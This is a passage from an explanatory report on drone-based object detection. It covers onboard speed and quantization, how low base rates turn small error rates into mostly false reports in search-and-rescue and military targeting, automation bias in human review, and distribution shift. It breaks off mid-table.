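The team paired 20 detectors with four trackers and scored how well each pair found cars and kept track of their identities. Cascade R-CNN with the tracker StrongSORT scored highest in the ordinary test, at 54.5, but fell to 21.9 when delay was counted. The best pair was then the much faster detector YOLO26-N with the same tracker, at 26.3. StrongSORT takes extra time because it compares objects' appearance. With the detector YOLOv8-N, it scored higher than the simpler tracker ByteTrack in the ordinary test (47.8 against 36.7) but slightly lower when delay was counted (23.9 against 24.4).

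Part of each drop comes from the scoring rule, which makes every result at least one frame, or two seconds, late. But Zhu and colleagues assumed that several identical computers shared the work so that no frame had to wait, and a drone with one computer would do worse.

### Speed on small onboard computers

Farooqui and colleagues timed six small detectors on the Jetson Orin Nano, using 16-bit arithmetic and 640-by-640-pixel images. The accuracy scores are for VisDrone's validation images at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

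| Detector | Inference (ms) | Frames per second | Peak power (W) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAF-YOLOv10 | 41.2 | 24.3 | 11.4 | 35.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 33.7 | 29.7 | 10.1 | 32.1 |
| YOLOv10n | 31.2 | 32.1 | 9.8 | 31.8 |
| OSD-YOLOv10 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 9.5 | 33.4 |
| YOLO11n | 26.8 | 37.3 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 24.1 | 41.5 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

YOLOv5n is 4.4 points behind LAF-YOLOv10 according to the paper's text, but 7.7 points behind according to its results. OSD-YOLOv10 is both faster and more accurate than YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n, so greater speed does not always mean lower accuracy here. The frame rates are 1,000 divided by the inference time in milliseconds, so they exclude the time taken by the camera, the tracker and the rest of the chain. LAF-YOLOv10 took 15.3 ms and drew 24.8 W on the larger AGX Orin.

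Software can matter as much as the choice of network. The fruit detector, YOLO26s, took 29 ms per image in PyTorch, the software in which researchers commonly train networks. Converting it to 16-bit arithmetic with TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for optimising a trained network for a particular chip, cut the time to 6 ms and lowered mAP by 0.2 to 0.5 points. YOLO26s was then five times faster than YOLOv10n in the table, although it is a larger network. It ran on a faster board, but that probably explains only part of the difference, so speeds from different papers are a poor basis for choosing a detector.

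Higher resolution brought some of the largest gains on VisDrone, but it slows detection in flight. An image 2,048 pixels square has about ten times as many pixels as one 640 pixels square. If inference time grows in proportion, YOLOv10n would need about 320 ms per image on the Orin Nano, and a drone at 15 m/s would fly 4.8 m in that time. *FlyPose* uses a small network even though it would miss tiny people in the background. With images 1,280 pixels wide, the network scored 53.6 on VisDrone's large objects and 18.4 on small ones.

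### Coarser arithmetic and smaller networks

A trained network normally stores its parameters as 32-bit numbers. Quantization uses fewer bits, usually 16 or 8, to save memory, energy and often time. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software chooses a step size and rounds each number to the nearest step:

number ≈ step size × whole number from −128 to 127

A large step covers a wide range of numbers but wipes out small differences between them.

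Running a network at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit rarely lowers accuracy much. In the fruit tests, it halved TensorRT's inference time and hardly changed the score. Eight-bit precision was no faster than 16-bit on that board and used 12–14% less energy, but the detector scored 2.1 to 3.9 points below the original. The loss varies a lot between networks. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.31 points at 8-bit precision on a Jetson.

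Accuracy at 8 bits also depends on how the software chooses the step size for rounding. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) tested an aerial person detector on a very low-power chip. The detector's average precision fell from 0.702 to 0.694 at 8 bits with a suitable method, but to 0.361 with the software library's default method.

Quantization can stop a detector from working at all. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a detector on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap general-purpose computer. Converting the whole network to 8 bits cut detection time from 1,929 to 793 ms, the fastest in the study on that computer, but the detector then found nothing in any image. Its last layer put box coordinates, which run from 0 to 640, in the same block of numbers as confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1. The whole block was rounded in steps of 7.71, so even a score of 0.85 became zero. Keeping the last part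 of the network at 32 bits fixed the problem but raised detection time to 1,406 ms.

8-bit arithmetic reduces detection accuracy most for small objects. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) converted three sizes of LW-DETR, a small transformer detector, to do every calculation in whole numbers. The table gives each model's VisDrone scores before conversion, after conversion, and after further training that simulated the rounding.

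| LW-DETR version | Small objects: before, after, retrained | Large objects: before, after, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6.6, 2.3, 4.1 | 42.2, 27.3, 31.9 |
| Small | 7.7, 5.5, 6.6 | 47.3, 40.8, 43.3 |
| Medium | 8.8, 4.2, 6.1 | 49.5, 37.1, 44.4 |

In all three versions, conversion reduced the score for small objects by about twice the percentage that it did for large ones, possibly because the converted network reads features from the nearest grid point instead of interpolating between points, which makes very small objects harder to locate. Most drones don't need such a strict conversion, because ordinary 8-bit systems leave some calculations at higher precision.

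Engineers often hope quantization will let them run a larger network. Doing so improved accuracy on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, where the retrained 8-bit Small version scored 43.7 and the original Tiny version scored 42.6. On VisDrone the larger network had no advantage, with scores of 15.6 and 15.7.

Some of the apparent loss in accuracy comes from the confidence threshold. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) quantized a detector that finds ships in satellite images. Recall fell by about 8 points, while precision stayed the same or rose slightly. The quantized network still responded to most of the missing ships but scored them below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of them but caused more false alarms. A team that quantizes its detector should therefore retune the threshold.

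Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least, and is usually followed by more training. Removing scattered individual parameters saves little time on ordinary chips, which still do the multiplications, so engineers often remove whole channels, the separate layers of a feature map. They can also design a network to do less computation from the start. Farooqui and colleagues applied the most computationally intensive filtering to only a quarter of the channels in YOLOv10n's backbone. This cut the network's parameters from 2.7 million to 2.3 million and raised its score at IoU 0.5 from 31.8 to 32.8.

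A model that needs less arithmetic can still run slower. BGF-YOLOv10 has fewer parameters than LAF-YOLOv10 and needs slightly less arithmetic, but the paper lists it at 37 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 131 for LAF-YOLOv10.

### Onboard or on the ground

A computer on the ground can run a far larger detector, but the drone has to send it the images. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second is about 1.5 gigabits a second. A drone's radio link may carry only a few megabits a second, so the drone has to compress the video by a factor of several hundred. Compression discards fine detail, which matters most for detecting small objects, and stores most frames as changes from earlier ones. A lost data packet can therefore corrupt later frames until the next complete one arrives.

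*Graph Neural Assisted Actor-Critic for Latency-Efficient Edge Vision System* (Noor, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for spotting other drones in no-fly zones. A very small detector runs on board and, when it is unsure about an object, sends a crop of the image to a larger detector on the ground. Each crop is a complete picture, so a lost packet cannot damage the next crop. Transmission took 45 ms, about half as long as with rival methods. But if the small detector produces no box for an object, the larger one never receives it.

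Their formula for the average transmission time of a crop shows the effect of a poor link:

time = S/R + T/2 + ((1 − q)/q) × (B/R + T + S/R)

If a drone sends a 200,000-bit crop to the ground over a link of 10 megabits a second with a round trip of 20 ms, the first attempt takes 30 ms and each retry adds 40 ms, ignoring the size of the short message that requests the retry. The average is about 30 ms when 99% of transmissions succeed. When only half succeed, the average rises to 70 ms, and one crop in eight takes at least 150 ms. A whole frame ten times the size of the crop would take 210 ms even on a perfect link.

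As q approaches zero, the delay grows without limit, and a drone that depends on the ground for detection can no longer detect targets. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 papers and found that disconnection was the threat mentioned most often, though this count reflects researchers' concerns rather than how often links fail. Other traffic on the network can also slow images down. *Perception-Aware Communication Middleware for Distributed Visual Perception in UAV Swarms* (2026) kept delays low for important images by giving them priority, though its developers still want to shorten the slowest transmissions.

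Onboard detection needs much less radio capacity. Five boxes of 20 bytes each, sent 30 times a second, come to 24 kilobits a second. But people on the ground cannot check a box without a picture, so a rescue team would still want an image of each possible hiker. That image can arrive a few seconds late without much harm.

### Heat and power

A chip that overheats throttles, meaning it lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran vision-language models, which answer questions about images and need much more computing power than small detectors, on a Raspberry Pi's main processor. Throttling began after 14 to 17 minutes and cut the speed by about 24%. With a separate AI accelerator, the same computer stayed below 56 °C and kept its speed. A Jetson in the same study peaked at 65 °C.

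Short benchmarks cannot reveal this kind of slowdown. The 1,000 timed runs of LAF-YOLOv10 on the Orin Nano would take about 41 seconds in total. If the board later slowed by 24%, each inference would take 54 ms instead of 41 ms. Whether the board would slow depends on its cooling. Propellers can blow air over an open board, but a rainproof case traps heat.

Software can switch to a lighter detector before the chip overheats. In a simulation, *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) compared ways of deciding when to switch. With systems that monitored only latency, the chip throttled (slowed down to cool itself) in every hot run. Monitoring temperature prevented this. But when the deadline was 25% longer, the latency-only system delivered more accurate results on time, because the lighter detectors could finish even on a throttled chip.

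The power used for detection also shortens the flight. LAF-YOLOv10 draws 11.4 W on the Orin Nano, which would cut a 30-minute flight by about two minutes if the drone needs 150 W to hover. The weight of the board would shorten it further.

### Is 20 or 30 frames a second real time?

Farooqui and colleagues cite 20 frames a second as the usual minimum for real-time use on drones flying below 30 km/h. At 30 km/h, a drone moves 0.4 m between frames. A minimum frame rate limits how much the scene can change between frames, but not how old each result is. A system could produce 20 results a second that were all two seconds out of date, and in two seconds a drone at 30 km/h flies 17 m.

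Li and colleagues argue that engineers should tune frame rate to the task. A high rate does not guarantee good results. The fruit-counting system processed every frame of its three test videos at 30 frames a second, but in its counting tests it missed 79 of the 213 apples that crossed the counting lines and recorded 15 crossings that did not match any apple.

Some tasks, such as searching for a hiker, need far fewer frames. From a height of 100 m, a full photograph from the camera in the earlier example covers about 100 m of ground along the flight path, so a drone flying at 15 m/s keeps each spot in view for nearly seven seconds. Running LAF-YOLOv10 on all 96 tiles of a photograph would take about four seconds on the Orin Nano, plus the time to cut and merge the tiles. The drone moves 60 m in those four seconds, so successive photographs overlap and the detector examines every spot at full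 resolution, with the hiker 18 pixels wide. A system that shrank the photographs and ran at 30 frames a second would process about 200 frames showing the hiker, but the hiker would be only about 2 pixels wide in each.

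## How do error rates turn into misidentifications?

A detector can be right about nearly every object and still be wrong in most of its reports. When the objects it is looking for are rare, even a low error rate across thousands of other objects produces more false reports than true ones. Looking again and having a person check the reports can remove many of the false ones, but only if these checks don't repeat the detector's mistakes.

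### When the sought object is rare

Suppose a drone surveys a district with 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are military trucks. The detector has a recall of 0.9, so it reports 45 of the 50. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, which here means it reports 2% of the other 9,950 vehicles as military trucks, producing 199 false reports. The operator receives 244 reports, and only 45 of them (18%) are correct.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. The base rate is the share of vehicles that really are military trucks, here 0.005:

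share of reports that are correct = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

This share is the detector's precision in that district. Even with the same two error rates, its precision is very different where military trucks are more or less common.

| Military trucks among 10,000 vehicles | True reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
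| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |

A manufacturer that tests its detector on equal numbers of military trucks and other vehicles can therefore truthfully advertise a precision of 98%, yet a buyer may find that only one report in five, or one in fifty, is correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving recall. In the district with 50 trucks, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise the share of correct reports from 18% to 69%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 20%.

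Searches for missing people have even lower base rates. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a two-step system on HERIDAL, a collection of photographs from mountain search exercises. The small detector YOLO11n picked the 16 most likely spots in each image, and a second network, meant for a computer on the ground, rescored them. The system found 53.7% of the people and made 0.64 false detections per image. The photographs contain about two people each, so roughly 62% of its detections were correct. If only one image in 1,000 showed a person, the same error rates would produce 640 false detections per 1,000 images and about an even chance of finding that person.

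*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes a real search of this kind. Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, went missing in southern Nara, Japan, in April 2023. Drone teams brought back photographs and video, from which the researchers took 18,759 images. They ran a detector trained on HERIDAL over these images. A hastily trained early version flagged 1,522 of them. The final version, which had a precision of 79% and a recall of 84% on HERIDAL's test images, flagged 1,377. The researchers looked through all the flagged images and passed four to the search teams. They reviewed another 5,234 images because of a different program, which looks for unusual colours, and passed on none. Wu-Murad was still missing when the paper was published.

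The detector often mistook rocks, bushes and branches for people. The terrain was unlike its training images, which probably raised its error rates, but most of its detections would have been false anyway because very few of the images could have shown the missing person. It reduced the number of images to review by more than 90%. This is only useful if the discarded images contained no people, and the detector routinely missed members of the search team who were in plain view.

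### What a second look adds

Suppose the drone flies back over the district and the detector processes the 244 reported vehicles again. If its errors on the second pass are independent of those on the first, it again reports 90% of the real trucks, about 40, and 2% of the other vehicles, about four. The share of correct reports rises from 18% to 91%.

Before the system looks at a vehicle, the odds that it is a military truck are 50 to 9,950. Each independent report multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45. One report raises the odds to 45 to 199, an 18% probability, and two raise them to about 10 to 1, or 91%. If the district had only five trucks, the probability would be 50% after two reports and 98% after three. But requiring several reports also misses real trucks. About 40 of the 50 would be reported on both of two looks, and about 36 on all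 of three.

The 91% figure assumes that errors on the two passes are independent. If the detector wrongly flags the same 199 vehicles on both passes and finds the same 45 trucks, the share of alarms that are correct stays at 18%. If half of the false alarms recur, the share rises only to 29%, and if one in ten recurs, it reaches 67%.

A hundred consecutive video frames of an object may contain little more information than one. A drone flying at 15 m/s and filming at 30 frames a second moves half a metre between frames, so the angle, light and background hardly change. A network given the same pixels produces the same output, and one given nearly the same pixels is likely to repeat its mistakes. If it mistakes a farm lorry under a tarpaulin for a military truck in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

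### Errors that last

Tracking software commonly combines frames as if their errors were independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how badly this can go wrong, using data from a car fitted with a laser scanner. In one scene, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together produced a false vehicle beside the road, with a confidence of only about 0.15 each time. Their simplified calculation takes four such detections in a row, and assumes that a fresh false detection in the same place is a hundred times less likely than a repeat detection of a real object:

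0.15⁴ ÷ (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) = 0.998

The tracker would therefore be 99.8% certain that it had found a vehicle, even though there has been no new information about the bicycle and the poles since the first detection.

Motro and Ghosh changed their tracker so that it could follow a suspected false object from frame to frame instead of treating each false detection as an independent event. This raised a standard tracking score, which penalises misses, false objects and swapped identities, from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. These results come from street scenes, and most of them rely on lasers, but the cause of the errors is not limited to cars.

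A cruder remedy is to discard anything that appears only briefly. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) deletes tracks shorter than five frames as probable false alarms. At 30 frames a second, that removes detections lasting less than a sixth of a second. But a boulder that the detector mistakes for a crouching person for three seconds produces a 90-frame track, which is kept. In thermal images taken from drones, Venkat and Anjali found that a short-term memory across frames cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame. Independent false alarms would seldom appear in the same place twice, so many of the remaining ones probably came from objects that the detector repeatedly misidentified.

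At two images a second, the 0.64 false detections per image from the HERIDAL test would come to about 77 a minute. Many of these could be the same few rocks, detected in image after image, so the operator may have far fewer separate alarms to check. But each one will look more convincing because it stays on the screen.

Misses also persist from one frame to the next. Someone walking behind a parked van, for example, stays hidden until they have passed it. Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, estimated that a common detector finds a given pedestrian in 53% of frames of street video. If each frame were independent, the detector would miss a pedestrian ten frames in a row about once in 1,900 attempts. Krejčí and colleagues found a mismatch between their data and the standard tracking model, which assumes this kind of independence. *Following the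 Flow* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small objects filmed with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Existing detectors found the objects in short bursts with frequent gaps.

A tracker that ignores this drops real objects too soon. In another example from Motro and Ghosh, a car that the tracker had followed for some time goes undetected for three steps. If the tracker treats the misses as independent, its estimate of the probability that the car still exists falls from 0.999 to 0.11. If it allows for objects that stay undetectable for a while, the estimate falls only to 0.875.

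The most worrying persistent misses are in Venkat and Anjali's own test flights, where they filmed a person who stayed still in ordinary clothing, like an injured hiker a search team needs to find. The person lay in the open at 117 m, sat by a tree at 90 m and was half under branches at 60 m. Even the best version of YOLO11n had that person among its 16 most likely locations in at most 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, the figure reached 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m. It reached 92% for someone in red walking along a gravel trail at 117 m. The tests covered one site and one or two people, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

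Average recall doesn't show whether more video would help a detector find the people it misses. A detector with a recall of 0.5 might find everyone in half of the frames, in which case a few seconds of video would reveal everybody. Another with the same recall might find the same half of the people in every frame and never find the rest, however long the video.

To make a second look more independent, the drone has to change something that caused the error. Motro and Ghosh assume that a false object is unlikely to be detected again from a different angle, and their false vehicle disappeared a few steps later as the car moved on. A drone can circle an object, descend, or use a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one. Running a different network on the same picture helps less than one might hope. When Venkat and Anjali's second network rescored YOLO11n's 16 spots, recall rose from 44.9% to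 53.7%, but they could not show that false detections fell. Changing the angle doesn't correct every error either, because an old army truck that a farmer has bought looks like an army truck from all sides.

### What each kind of error costs

In a search for a hiker, a false alarm means that someone checks a picture or, at worst, walks to the spot for nothing. A miss can lead to the hiker's death, partly because it affects what the searchers do next. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that she is in a certain valley, and the detector finds nothing when the drone flies over it. If the detector's recall is 0.54, the chance that she is there falls to 10%, and the team may sensibly move on. If its recall for a motionless person in dull clothing is really 0.05, the chance falls only to 19%, so the team has marked the valley as searched after learning almost nothing about whether she is there.

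In an attack, a false alarm can mean that a civilian object is mistaken for a military one. Each of the 199 false reports in the example is a civilian lorry, bus or van. A miss matters less if it only lets a military truck escape attack, but it matters a great deal if it overlooks a civilian, because the commander's estimate of the expected harm then leaves that person out. This can happen to people who walk into the area around a target or who were under a roof or a tree all along.

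In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a United Nations report on data problems in autonomous systems, describes a case in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who rely on that rating have no reason to doubt it and perhaps no time to check. The article also describes a company's October 2020 sales demonstration of software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. In the company's video, the software marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

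### Choosing between misses and false alarms

Venkat and Anjali's two-step system found more people at a lower confidence threshold but also made more false detections. At a threshold meant to allow 0.5 false detections per image, it found 53.7% of the people and made 0.64 false detections per image. At a lower threshold, meant to allow 1, it found 61.6% and made 1.15. At those rates, the lower threshold would find about eight more of every 100 people and add about 500 false detections per 1,000 images.

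Whether that is a good bargain depends on the relative cost of the errors. If the software's probabilities can be trusted, which is a separate problem of calibration, the cheapest rule is to act on a report when

probability that it is correct > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A rescue team that considers a missed hiker 1,000 times worse than a wasted glance should look at anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being the hiker. Someone who considers an attack on a civilian vehicle ten times worse than letting a military truck go would need a probability above 91% that the vehicle is a military truck. In the district with 50 trucks, the probability after a single report is only 18%. Two reports barely reach the threshold, and only if they are independent. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and many people would put it much higher.

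The formula also shows why one threshold for all classes makes little sense. If the software is meant to protect bystanders, it should have a low threshold for "person", so that it misses few of them, and a high threshold for "military truck".

Some systems use two thresholds for the same class. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search in which one operator supervises several drones. When a detection scores between the two thresholds, the drone keeps scanning. If the score then passes the higher threshold, the drone alerts the operator, who has to approve the find. Otherwise it drops the detection. This gives the operator fewer detections to check, but a casualty whose score stays below the higher threshold is missed without anyone seeing the image.

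A threshold that gives the chosen balance between missed targets and false alarms in one place may not do so in another. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for YOLO11n at one location and applied them unchanged at others, where the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. A team that accepted one false detection per image could get three.

### Does a human check catch the errors?

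A person who reviews the detector's reports is in effect taking another look at each vehicle. Suppose a reviewer of the 244 reported vehicles accepts 95% of the real trucks and rejects 90% of the false ones. The reviewer then approves about 43 real trucks and 20 misidentified vehicles, so 68% of the approved reports are correct, which is a large improvement. The actual rejection rate may be lower than 90%, because the reviewer often sees the same blurred pixels that the detector misclassified, now with a box and a label drawn on them.

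The machine's label can influence the person reviewing it. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. It includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a strict way to measure the effect of wrong advice. People first judge an image alone, then see the machine's answer, and researchers count how often they switch from a correct judgement to a wrong one.

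Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a strong effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but the participants did not know this.

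| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's opinions were random, so participants would have lost nothing by sticking to their answers. Its agreement was no evidence that they were right, but it raised their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

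The task tested memory more than recognition, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model how armed forces identify targets. The symbol was gone when participants reconsidered their answers, so they could not check it again, and they never learned who had been right. It was not unreasonable for them to give weight to a second opinion under those conditions, and people who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. The result is still relevant to a reviewer looking at a dozen grey pixels who never learns what the object was.

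Future officers did much better on a task with visible evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which had run the same experiment on the public in nine countries.

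In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public when they considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

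The cadets' advantage may come less from military training than from being able to do the task. They got 77% right during practice, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also answered three years apart and differed in other ways. The safest conclusion is that people who can check the evidence themselves are harder to mislead.

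Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in 44–45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. It is unclear from the study whether they distrusted the AI or trusted their first answer. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

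The largest experiment with serving personnel also found more distrust than trust. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting aid. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study and law lecturer at the University of Haifa, writes that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers. The difference was largest when a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information.

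He warns that this is a single study. It also measured reluctance to approve a machine's recommendations rather than the ability to tell which ones are wrong. A reviewer who rejected a tenth of all reports at random would look cautious, but the share of correct reports would stay at 18%.

Explanations made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the software's recommendations. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) found the same tendency when the software was wrong. In one of its scenarios, five specialists accepted a drone's mistaken decision and believed that a person was present, and explanations made such errors worse. So explanations seem to raise acceptance in general. An explanation helps the reviewer catch errors only if it provides something to check, such as a sharper picture or a second source.

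*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work resembling their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues' 58% and 67% therefore may not apply directly to military analysts. But experts in experiments know they are being watched, and they don't have to review hundreds of pictures during a night shift.

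The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, though it would be expected to, since checking takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more when they were hurried and another in which they relied on it less. The West Point experiment set time limits but did not compare its results with unhurried decisions. Reviewing the 244 reports takes about four hours at one minute each and about 40 minutes at ten seconds each, but in ten seconds a reviewer can do little except judge whether the box looks plausible.

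Misses are the hardest detector errors for people to correct, because someone who reviews only the software's reports never sees the objects it missed. Even when people see the whole image, they seem not to make up for missing boxes. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024), people counted sea creatures in pictures with boxes drawn on them. Adding enough false boxes to double the total made the counts less accurate and slowed people down, to about 22 seconds per picture. Removing half of the correct boxes also made the counts less accurate, but people spent no longer on those pictures than on pictures with every box in place, apparently because they did not notice that they needed to search harder.

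A better detector may weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation bias by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes may still fall because the machine makes fewer, but people are more likely to miss the ones it does make.

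### Can software prevent human mistakes?

People misidentify objects even without software, so the fair comparison is between people who use it and people who don't. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) made this comparison with 120 observers, who searched computer-generated street scenes for people holding weapons. Each scene contained 20 people, zero to three of them armed. In some sessions, a detector marked each person as probably armed or unarmed.

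With the detector's help, observers mistook fewer unarmed people for armed ones, whether they had found more or fewer of the armed people than the detector did. But the observers who had found fewer did no better with its help than the detector did alone, so their check added little. The detector's task was easier than it would be on a drone, because it was always given the people's locations and only had to classify them. It is also an old model, and a current one would probably help more.

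*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the American research organisation CNA, proposes software designed specifically to protect civilians. It draws on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. One recurring problem is that operators fixate on the target and fail to notice people arriving nearby. Object detection software could monitor the surroundings and alert them. Software could also compare the latest images with those used for the original estimate of civilian harm and flag changes, such as an extra car beside a building. A third program could warn operators when they have started following a civilian car instead of the original vehicle. The report also proposes software that recognises protected symbols such as the red cross.

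Errors in a system that alerts operators to civilians have different consequences from errors in one that proposes targets. A false alert may delay an attack or prevent a lawful one. If the system misses a civilian, the operators are no worse informed than they would be without it, provided they keep watching.

Whether an alert reduces the number of missed civilians depends on which civilians it detects and whether operators keep looking. Suppose that operators on their own notice six of every ten civilians who enter the area and miss four. An alert that independently finds seven in ten would cut the misses from 4 to 1.2. If people and software tend to miss the same civilians, such as those under trees, as many as three in ten could still go unseen, which is better than four. But if the software finds only three in ten and the operators come to rely on it and stop looking, seven in ten go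 unseen, which is worse than having no alert. Researchers would have to measure the operators and the software together to find out which of these happens.

Lewis and Ilachinski see no armed forces seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. They point out that precision weapons, often credited with protecting civilians, were bought to hit targets more effectively. Precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters.

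More accurate software could also increase the total harm if it leads to more attacks. Shereshevsky considers this a more profound risk than automation bias, though he presents it as a theoretical argument, not a finding. He compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if the software halved the share of misidentified targets, the number of misidentifications would rise about 90-fold if forces attacked every target it generated.

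## What happens when the scene differs from the training data?

A detector is usually less accurate on scenes unlike its training images. In published tests, the loss ranges from a few points to more than three quarters of the score. The best-supported remedy is to train on labelled images from the new setting. Such images are often scarce, and each round of training changes the model, so engineers have to test it again.

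### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) classifies it by what changes. The paper uses x for the input (here an image of an object) and y for its correct label.

In covariate shift, the mix of images the detector receives, p(x), changes, but the correct label for a given image, p(y|x), does not. For example, a detector that has only seen trucks on dark soil may miss a truck on snow. A new season, terrain, flying height or camera can cause this shift, and so can a worn mount that lets the camera shake.

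In label shift, the classes become more or less common while the objects in each class look the same, so p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles in the training images are trucks, and a vehicle that scores 0.8 for "truck" really is one four times in five. The odds are then 4 to 1. If only one vehicle in 100 is a truck in the area where the drone flies, the odds for the same score become

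4 × (1/99) ÷ (1/4) = 0.16

which is a probability of about 14%. The wrong base rate is built into the detector's scores.

In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, so the probability of that label for a given image, p(y|x), changes too. If an army starts using ordinary white pickups, the label "civilian vehicle" may no longer be correct for a picture it once fit. A better camera doesn't help, because the picture is the same as before.

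A class that was missing from the training data causes a distinct problem for detectors, though Hodge and colleagues treat it as a form of label shift. An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes and no label for objects outside it. It either reports nothing or gives the object the label of a class it resembles. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, gives the example of a disaster team that needs to find overturned vehicles or temporary shelters, which were never on the detector's list.

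These shifts often occur together. If a detector trained on aerial images of Chinese cities is flown over a Norwegian army range, the scene may have snow, fewer cars, and tanks, which were absent from the training data.

### Civilian detectors on military footage

Liezenga and colleagues measured how well public detectors work without any military training images. Their test footage comes from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. Only the project's partners have the footage, so no public model can have trained on it. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, in which annotators had marked 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, howitzers, armoured personnel carriers, cars and vans, some partly hidden by trees.

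The team tested six generations of YOLO and two transformer detectors, RT-DETR and D-FINE, most of them in several sizes. They ran each model as downloaded, then again after fine-tuning it, or training it further, on the VisDrone benchmark of drone images from Chinese cities. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | Air views: before, after fine-tuning | Ground views: before, after fine-tuning |
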